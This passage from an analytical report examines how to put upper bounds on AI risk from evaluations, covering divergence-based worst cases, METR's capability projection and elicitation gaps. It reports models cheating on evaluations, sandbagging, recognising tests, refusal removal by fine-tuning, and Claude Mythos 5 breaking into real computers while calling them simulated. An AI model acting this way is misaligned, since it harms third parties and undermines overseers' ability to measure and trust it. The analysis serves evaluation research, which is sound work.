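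Rényi divergences are a family of measures indexed by an order α, and they approach relative entropy as α falls to 1. At higher orders, they are more sensitive to a distribution making a rare event many times more likely. Blanchet and Murthy prove that for any α above 1, the worst case around a Gumbel tail is still light-tailed. The figures below come from their formula for the worst-case probability of a single event, and all use a distance limit of 0.1.

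| Probability under the fitted tail | Worst case, relative entropy | Worst case, Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | 0.033% |

Under relative entropy, making the event 10,000 times rarer lowers the worst case only about sevenfold. The robust loss responded weakly to better evidence about a single rare incident for the same reason. Under the Rényi divergence of order 2, the worst case falls further as the event becomes rarer. Limiting this divergence is equivalent to limiting the Gini index, the other penalty that satisfies the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues.

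For harm that has a ceiling, relative entropy still gives a finite answer. Suppose any harmful reply among the 100,000 queries in the example would cost 100. The chance of one is about 12%, so the expected loss is 12, and at λ = 20 the robust loss is 59. (How to choose λ is a separate problem.)

In a study of rainfall, a moderate choice of divergence gave a worst case that an engineer could build for. Blanchet and Murthy took the wettest day of each year over 48 years at a site in south-west England and estimated the daily rainfall that only one year in 100 would exceed. A standard fit gave 99 millimetres, and another common method gave 106. Using a Rényi divergence of order 2 and a distance limit estimated from the data, they got a worst case of 132. Higher orders give less cautious bounds, however, and a developer should not choose one only because it gives a more convenient number. If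 there is a good chance that the test missed a whole class of attacks, the more pessimistic bound from relative entropy may be appropriate.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, only in greater numbers. They did not test what happens when this assumption fails. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the system and that users may find new uses for it.

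Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. They also used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups and few were new.

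Showing that the two distributions are close overall isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum construct pairs of distributions that are almost identical by relative entropy but have very different extremes. In one pair, the distributions are about 0.00001 nats apart, yet their one-in-a-million scores differ by at least 5. On the score that Jones and colleagues use, that could be the difference between elicitation probabilities of 7% and 98%. The guarantee on expected loss still holds, because relative entropy adds up over independent queries. Over a million queries, the distance comes to about 9 nats, and the bound rises accordingly.

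A limit on the tail itself is more useful. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if a developer can argue that high-scoring queries will be at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the developer can allow for the shift by reading the forecast at ten times the planned number of queries. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%, or to about 20% after also allowing for bad luck with the earlier factor of 20. Outsiders can dispute a factor of ten more easily than a distance in nats, because they can compare it with how often such queries appear in the logs of similar products. The result still depends on the line being right.

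Some newer methods avoid extrapolation but still need a distribution of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts from another model's vocabulary and search for severe behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts reach one level of severity and 10% of those reach the next, then 1% of all prompts reach the second level, and a few more stages lead to much rarer events. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts from a different model, so they call their figures "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

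The assumption of random queries is especially weak for deliberate misuse. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings and shares the best one changes which queries the system receives. A developer could treat the attackers' search as part of the deployment and count every wording they might try, which can make *n* far larger than an estimate based on the number of users. Test results can also fail to predict behaviour in deployment if the system recognises a test and behaves differently, even when the queries are identical.

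## Projecting capability months ahead

A developer may use a new AI system internally for months before releasing it, so the successor to a tested system could do harm before any outsider has examined it. In November 2025, METR therefore tried to put an upper bound on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, as part of its evaluation of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Enough time has passed to compare the projection with what happened.

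METR had made a looser forecast earlier that year, when it evaluated GPT-5. It concluded that further "incremental" development was very unlikely to lead to the dangers it was studying, and defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A much larger improvement would not have counted as incremental, so it could not have proved the forecast wrong. METR acknowledged this risk of circularity and used a calendar date in the new forecast.

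### How METR reached 13 hours 25 minutes

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times, as it does to get the interval for a single horizon. From each resample, it estimated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. Estimating the two together makes sense because their errors are linked. For example, a resample with few hard tasks raises every model's horizon.

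METR also moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable system internally before the release. This gave the projection about seven months of growth by April 2026 instead of five. Within each resample, METR applied the growth rate to the starting horizon. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

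A system that started at 2 hours 42 minutes would reach that figure in seven months if its horizon doubled every three months. A system that started at the top of the interval would reach it in the same time if its horizon doubled every 5.8 months. METR's resamples combine errors in the starting horizon with errors in the growth rate, so neither error has to be extreme for the projection to be that high.

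METR judged the risk using a ceiling of 20 hours, about 1.5 times the calculated figure, because it thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give a lower upper bound than that. It chose the 60-day period before hearing anything from OpenAI about it. METR says that confidential information it received later justifies the 20-hour ceiling, but people outside the two organisations cannot check this.

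### What the bound assumes

The projection assumes that the trend will not break. METR says an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could make the extrapolation wrong, but it did not estimate how likely either was. If the trend continued and METR had modelled it properly, errors from the limited data would rarely push the figure above the 97.5th percentile, 13 hours 25 minutes. Because the percentile leaves out the chance that either condition fails, it does not mean OpenAI had a 97.5% chance of staying below that figure.

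METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically and knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. If one of these statements were false, the starting horizon could be too low, which would make every later figure too low by the same factor.

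OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some of METR's own choices also affect the result. METR reviewed attempts in which the model appeared to have cheated and marked 14 of them as failures. It also found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. If it had counted those attempts as successes and dropped those tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval, for a model that already existed, is higher than METR's bound for April 2026. METR still considered a horizon of that size far from concerning. The bootstrap did not include these alternatives,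 so the 97.5th percentile does not account for them.

### How METR connected hours to harm

A time horizon can't be used to judge danger until someone links it to a harm. METR considered two developments that it thinks could come before an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a rapid increase in AI capability. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system gets the money and computers it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down.

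METR judged whether a system with a 20-hour horizon could do either by describing tasks that it thought would take an expert programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game using only what can be learned by playing it. A system at the 20-hour ceiling would still fail at such tasks more than half the time. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or around five hours, so the system would also fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a day.

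METR argued that such a system would be too unreliable to speed up research tenfold. People would have to review and correct its code, which in at least some areas probably takes more than 10% as long as writing it. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, spending a tenth of the original time on review would limit the speed-up to tenfold. Reaching that speed would therefore require almost complete automation with very little checking. Rogue replication would require the system to be reliable at still more complex work while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

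METR also expected AI systems to do worse in practice than on its tasks. Systems that could solve many hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive, even on short tasks, when time horizons were already about an hour.

Later data show a gap in the same direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as a reason to distrust the projections. For someone who wants an upper bound, overestimating is the safer error, but if a company found a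 way to close the gap, real-world ability could rise quickly while the measured horizon stayed on trend.

The least formal part of METR's argument is the inference from a time horizon in hours to a level of risk. METR concluded that the risk of takeover from on-trend OpenAI systems over those six months was "very low", but it gave no probability and no formula for deriving one from a time horizon. It also left out misuse, biological weapons and sabotage of the developer's own work.

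### What happened to OpenAI's models

OpenAI's later models are the fairest test of the forecast, because METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's releases and meant the bound to apply to that company. aigazine reports a horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results in February 2026. That estimate may be too high, because METR corrected its fitting procedure two weeks later.

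METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026, at the end of the period. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives its horizon as 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure is less than half of METR's bound and the second is just below it, but the second isn't directly comparable because METR's forecast started from a horizon that excluded cheating. With cheating included, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. Raising the bound in the same proportion gives 19 hours, so GPT-5.4 stays well below the bound under either rule.

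The change of task suite further complicates the comparison, because METR made its forecast with the original suite and measured GPT-5.4 with the larger one. If the switch raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, and the later correction lowered it by 0 to 20%, its starting horizon would be 3.3 to 4.2 hours on the new scale. The equivalent bound for April would be 17 to 21 hours. GPT-5.4's horizon is well below that, but the top of the range exceeds the 20-hour ceiling that METR used in its risk judgement.

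OpenAI may also have had an unreleased system in April that was better than GPT-5.4. METR's log of measurements, last updated in May, has no horizon for GPT-5.5. The next OpenAI model with a published horizon is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) reported on in late June. If we apply the same 60-day allowance to that report, OpenAI could have had a similar system by the end of April.

| How METR treats Sol's cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
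|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Under its usual scoring rule, Sol's estimated horizon is below the bound, but the interval extends to twice the 20-hour ceiling. With cheating counted as success, the estimate is more than 20 times the bound. In November, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of only 1.4. That choice looked minor when METR made the forecast, but it now determines whether the forecast succeeded.

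The bound probably held for OpenAI's models under the scoring rule METR used to set it. But one success is weak evidence for the method, because even a method whose bounds failed a third of the time would probably pass a single test.

### Faster progress elsewhere

Anthropic's models came much closer to the bound or passed it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction, and METR published its first measurement of the model only three months after the forecast. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That estimate is above 13 hours 25 minutes but at the edge of what the suite could measure, and the interval includes the 20-hour ceiling.

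These results don't refute METR's forecast, which was not about Anthropic. But a government that wanted to know what any company might have built by April would have needed a higher bound. The best system from several companies can easily exceed a projection based on one company's systems, because only one company needs to make unusually fast progress in half a year.

The wide intervals make all of these comparisons less certain. METR (2026) reported that the larger suite gave tighter estimates for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the upper end was more than five times the estimate, because the model could do most of the tasks in the suite.

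In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is its 50% horizon, it is close to the 40-hour threshold in Cotra's January forecast.

### Growth rates as models in *Q*

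METR's percentile allows for sampling error within one kind of model, in which OpenAI's horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate. An analyst who uses the robust criterion would also consider other growth rates that were defensible in November 2025, several of which were already public. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and discussed a more recent doubling time of about four months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

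The doubling time had shrunk by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. If it shrank by the same proportion again, it would be 99 days. An analyst who thought this might happen could have included a three-month model in *Q* before the results came in, even though nobody had yet measured a doubling time that short.

The table shows GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's projected horizon in April 2026 at each rate. The last two columns include two extra months of growth for the 60 days.

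| Doubling time | Five months of growth | With 60 days' backdating | Backdated, from the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 h 26 min | 5 h 24 min | 11 h 40 min |
| 4 months | 6 h 25 min | 9 h 5 min | 19 h 37 min |
| 3 months | 8 h 34 min | 13 h 36 min | 29 h 24 min |

If *Q* contains only the first two rates, the worst case is 19 hours 37 minutes, just below METR's ceiling. Adding the three-month rate raises it to more than 29 hours. METR's ceiling therefore covered ambiguity between the two trends it had published, but not a further acceleration. The last column is stricter than a 97.5th percentile because *Q* includes both the sampling interval and the growth rates, so its worst case combines a starting estimate at the top of that interval with the fastest growth rate.

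GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours falls between the first two entries in the second column, so the three-month model looked unnecessarily cautious in April, but it looks better after a full year. Twelve months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes gives 9 hours at a seven-month doubling time, 22 hours at four months and 43 hours at three months. GPT-6 Astra's working week is closest to the three-month figure, although METR measured it on a different suite. An analyst who had dropped the three-month model in April because it predicted too much would have had a set without the closest model by November.

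A forecast can also be wrong about when a trend will slow. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Faisal reports the same tenfold rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, from METR's update in November 2026, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. A model with a slowdown could still belong in *Q*, but it would not lower the worst case while *Q* also contained a faster model.

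### The shape of the trend

All of these models assume a constant doubling time. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But an exponential that fits past results can be hard to distinguish from a curve whose doubling time shortens slightly.

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon after seven months would be 9.6 hours, instead of 9.1 with a constant doubling time. After two years it would be more than six times as long as the constant-doubling projection, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. An analyst can therefore mostly ignore the shape of the curve when projecting half a year ahead, but over two years the shape could matter more than anything the bootstrap measures.

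Whether the doubling time is constant also depends on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so a steadily improving system's time horizon would grow quickly across that range and then appear to slow down. A similar flat range among longer tasks could make the horizon jump without any breakthrough.

Errors in human task times affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Over seven months, cutting a four-month doubling time by 10% raises the projection by about 14%. Multiplying METR's starting horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by 2.3 raises it to about 31 hours. For a forecast a few months ahead, an analyst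 should probably worry more about errors in the starting horizon than about errors in the estimated growth rate, unless the growth rate itself changes.

### When the trend breaks

One such change may already have begun when METR published its forecast. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

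A doubling of progress is still far from METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up. The two aren't directly comparable, because the threshold measures how fast researchers work, while overall progress also depends on computing power. METR needed a year and unusual access to a company to estimate the change, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A bound that holds only if the trend doesn't break is hard to use if people learn of a break many months later.

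Whether the trend broke also depends on the measure. The estimate for Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Faisal reports that METR's horizons were still on an exponential trend. An acceleration that is obvious on one scale can look like a modest change in doubling time on another.

If a break like this had doubled OpenAI's pace from the start of METR's projection, cutting the doubling time from four months to two, the horizon would have been 30.5 hours after seven months. An analyst could add the two-month model to *Q*, but someone could then propose a one-month model or a sudden jump, and the set would have no natural end. At some point it is better to rely on the penalty for misspecification than to keep adding growth rates.

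Suppose that OpenAI's security plans are adequate only for systems with a horizon of up to 20 hours, and that passing 20 hours by April would cause a loss of 100. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a log-normal distribution describes the sampling error well. Each growth rate, with the 60-day backdating, then gives a probability of passing 20 hours. For simplicity, each model includes this sampling error, so no models are added to *Q* to account for it. The loss and λ = 20 are invented.

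| Doubling time | Chance of passing 20 hours | Expected loss | Robust loss at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.04% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2% | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| 3 months | 16% | 16 | 64.5 |

With only the first two models in *Q*, the max-min rule gives an expected loss of 2.2. If the pace doubled, making the two-month rate correct, the chance of passing 20 hours would be 86% and the expected loss would be 86. That distribution is about 2.9 nats from the four-month model. Under the guarantee, the expected loss can then be at most 29.1 plus 20 times the distance, or about 86. This bound almost exactly matches the expected loss at the faster pace, but it is available only to someone who was prepared to allow for a distance of 2.9 nats.

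If the three-month model is also in *Q*, the same break is only 1.2 nats away. The bound is 88, nearly the same as before, but most of it now comes from the robust loss and much less from the allowance for distance. The analyst can defend either a fast growth model with evidence or a large allowance for models that are wrong. Evidence about growth is easier for others to examine, so the fast model is worth adding when there is a real case for it.

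Regular testing would also help, because it shortens the period each projection has to cover. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months but only 1.4 in two. If the pace doubles unnoticed, those factors become 8 and 2. A developer that tests its best internal system every two months could still miss the start of a break, but its previous bound would be too low by a factor of 1.4, instead of 2.8 with tests every six months.

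## Abilities that tests fail to bring out

METR's projection started from a measured time horizon, and METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing had held back the system's performance in the test. If a test brings out only part of what a system can do, the underestimate carries through every later step of the calculation.

### Stand-ins for users and for the system itself

Redwood Research describes elicitation as testing with stand-ins. A red team stands in for the system's future users, and judging how well it does so mostly means comparing the two groups' size and skill. A version of the system that testers have pushed to cause as much harm as it can stands in for the system's own behaviour after release. This second stand-in is harder to judge, because the deployed system might outperform it for reasons nobody has seen yet.

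The stand-in that takes the least work is a "helpful-only" version, trained to carry out every request, including harmful ones. Prompting this version gives an upper bound on the system's abilities only if testers have listed the ways the system might underperform, the training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. A system might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also avoid harmful tasks out of habit, or copy how a person would do a task when a better method exists.

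The list may be incomplete. Training also removes only what shows up during training. An aversion to harm would appear in many tasks, so training on a few dangerous ones would probably remove it, but sandbagging on one or two important tasks might never appear. A developer could argue that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely because the system seems unable to plan it, or because its scores follow the trend of earlier systems. Redwood Research thought the systems available when it wrote could barely reason this way, but that is less reassuring about newer systems. Scores on many tasks also don't follow a smooth trend, which weakens the second argument.

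Fine-tuning the system on the dangerous task is a stronger method, but it needs further assumptions. One is that any underperformance in the test would also appear in training. For example, a developer might train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five. If the system holds back only on one of the test tasks, such as colluding with other AI systems, the underperformance never appears in training, where it could be corrected.

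The training must also penalise underperformance enough to remove it. Human graders may not recognise a better answer, and human demonstrations may be worse than the system's own methods. In RE-Bench, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. A handful of demonstrations may also be too few. Training may leave rare underperformance in place, because correcting it barely improves the training score. This matters when a single success could cause the harm.

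### How much more testers can find

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a benchmark of programming problems to compare AI systems in a basic software set-up with systems in the best externally built set-ups. In late 2024, the better set-ups raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute can't tell whether set-ups now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

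More computation can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems much larger budgets of tokens, the pieces of text that a system reads and writes. The systems could also submit many answers to each problem, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
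|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains vary too much to support one correction for every test. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so it represents about one and a half extra solutions per system. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Someone trying to break into a computer often gets this kind of feedback, because they can see whether the attempt worked.

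The cybersecurity results matter most for misuse. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten systems were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this large budget did not show their full ability. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer systems usually reach higher scores with large budgets. A correction based on older systems may therefore be too small for newer ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

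In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of AI systems that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable system from scratch.

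Researchers first trained an AI system to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another version on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the system no longer refused and could browse the web. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released system scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Fine-tuning barely helped with the hacking exercises, which the system hadn't been refusing. It mostly failed them through poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon. Without hints, it solved none of the simulated networks.

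OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold, outscored the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss on nearly every test. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned system did not reach that threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

This is much better evidence for an upper bound than a test of the released system would have been, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the system's maximum ability. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain something by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimate that with 367 tries per exercise the system would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. Needing that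 many tries would probably deter someone trying to attack a live network unnoticed, but not someone searching public code for flaws. As with any downloadable system, methods invented later could also raise the system's abilities above the bound.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 AI systems 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each system by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the systems scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest system in each company's family did best. Using the same questions for every system lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so this measurement also understated some systems' ability.

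A system can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open systems and found that recognition and behaviour change can diverge substantially. Experiments disagree about how much recognition affects behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that adding remarks about being tested to a system's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the system acted covertly. Another group found at most small effects on the answers of open systems. A system may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks is not good evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

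An AI's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem when the same suspicion would arise in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A request to shut down a power station's safety system might look like a test wherever it appeared, so an AI would probably react to it similarly after deployment. Fake-looking files would arouse suspicion only in the test, so the result would be weaker evidence about deployment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the AI appeared to recognise the test. Declining is probably better than reporting a number without knowing how to correct it for that recognition.

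There is less evidence that systems underperform deliberately. In a report covering systems released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that systems could sometimes underperform when told to, but it had seen no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. O'Brien is more worried, writing in *Evaluation Awareness* that recognising a test has in some cases enabled systems to underperform and look less dangerous.

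*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify systems that underperform on purpose and restore their full performance. One team built five systems, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one system correctly without further training and two when it could train the systems, and both results are worse than guessing. But training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming systems. Prompting and training on other tasks did not do so reliably.

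The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest systems too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. This hardly matters for an upper bound, because evaluators need only the higher score, not the reason the first one was low. The result is encouraging, but Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance built in on purpose may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. They also used only tasks with clear correct answers.

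### A real network mistaken for a simulation

The opposite mistake can also make test results misleading. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude systems broke into real computers during hacking exercises. The instructions said the systems had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions were followed by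 reasoning in which it clearly stated that the systems were real.

In July, Anthropic said that the systems appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too much on what the systems wrote. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the network was real, the system acknowledged this possibility far more often in its reasoning but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the network was real stopped the original plan.

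Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal a problem this severe. None of them combined mixed signals about what was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Short tests might have missed the problem anyway, since the real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

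Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer systems did so in 31% and 33%. The newer systems did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same on a real network. The test could overstate the danger if they would recognise a real network, or understate it if real work lasts longer and gives them more reasons to dismiss evidence that the network is real.

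### Why more trials do not help

Tests are more likely to understate a system's ability than to overstate it, because a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. The main exception is cheating, which makes a system look more capable than it is if evaluators don't detect it. Every system examined for the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. Evaluators can partly correct for this by reading the records of successful runs. A failed run gives them much less to check, because an ability the system didn't use leaves no record.

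Suppose a system succeeds at an attack in 20% of attempts during a test, but would succeed in 40% with better elicitation. The 95% interval is about 12% to 28% with 100 trials, and 19% to 21% with 10,000. If the analyst includes only the values inside the interval in *Q*, the extra trials remove the values closest to the true rate of 40%.

The penalty for misspecification is meant to cover errors like this, but relative entropy depends only on the two distributions and not on why they differ. It is 0.105 nats whether the success rate moves from 20% up to 40% or down to 4.3%. This symmetry doesn't invalidate the bound, because the worst case is always the higher rate when success is harmful. But the penalty doesn't account for the evidence that tests usually err on the low side.

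The size in nats of the same proportional error also depends on the measured rate. If a test measures half the true success rate, its result is 0.0004 nats from the truth when the measured rate is 0.1%, and 0.45 nats away when it is 45%. An allowance of 0.1 nats would therefore be far too large for the first test and too small for the second.

The problem gets worse when errors share a cause. Suppose attackers make ten attempts and each success causes a loss of 10. The test implies an expected loss of 20, but the true figure is 40. If the analyst's model treats the attempts as independent, the distances for the attempts add up to 1.05 nats, even though a single flaw explains all ten errors. With λ = 100, the robust loss is only 20.8, barely above the 20 obtained by ignoring misspecification. The guarantee adds 100 × 1.05 to this and gives a bound of about 125, which is useless because the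 loss cannot exceed 100.

### Adding underperformance to *Q*

The analyst can instead represent underperformance with a structured model in which the true success rate is twice the measured one. This is reasonable if, for example, better elicitation has doubled scores on similar tests. The table compares this approach with lowering λ. The last column gives the robust loss for the earlier example of a rare incident, with a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 100, and assumes that the test for that incident had no elicitation problem.

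| Success rates in *Q* | λ | Robust loss, ten attempts | Bound if the true rate is 40% | Robust loss, rare incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20.8 | 125 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 10 | 29.5 | 40.0 | 31.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 41.2 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| 20% and 40% | 100 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 0.17 |

Lowering λ to 10 gives the tightest bound, equal to the true expected loss of 40. But to state that bound, the developer must allow for a distance of 1.05 nats, and calculating that distance requires assuming a true rate of 40%. An analyst willing to assume that rate might as well put it in *Q*, where others can see and dispute it.

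The robust loss itself is at least as large as the true expected loss only when λ falls to about 5. A developer who used that λ throughout would also treat the rare incident as nearly 400 times worse than at λ = 100, even though nothing is wrong with the test for that incident. With a hundred attempts that each cause a loss of 1, λ would have to fall to about 0.5 to have the same effect. The structured model doesn't need this adjustment, and it still gives a robust loss of about 40 at λ = 100.

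The remedy works only if the correction is roughly the right size. If the true rate were 60%, the expected loss would be 60, well above the robust loss of 41.2. Doubling is at the upper end of what McFadyen and colleagues measured for repeated answers with feedback, where scores rose by factors of 1.13 to 2.03. Those factors provide little evidence about deliberate underperformance, which could hide almost any amount of ability.

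Multiplying the measured score also fails when that score is zero, because the event stays in the blind spot, which no value of λ can correct. The error can be large, as with gpt-oss, whose refusals gave it a score that would still be zero after doubling, while the fine-tuned system scored above the experts. The analyst then needs a success rate from another source, such as a fine-tuned version of the system.

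Someone could always propose a model in which the system hides all of its ability and would succeed every time. The expected loss would then be 100, and the bound would be useless to the developer. A structured model needs a stated rationale, so it is fair to ask for evidence, such as a jump in the score after fine-tuning or signs that the system recognised this particular test.

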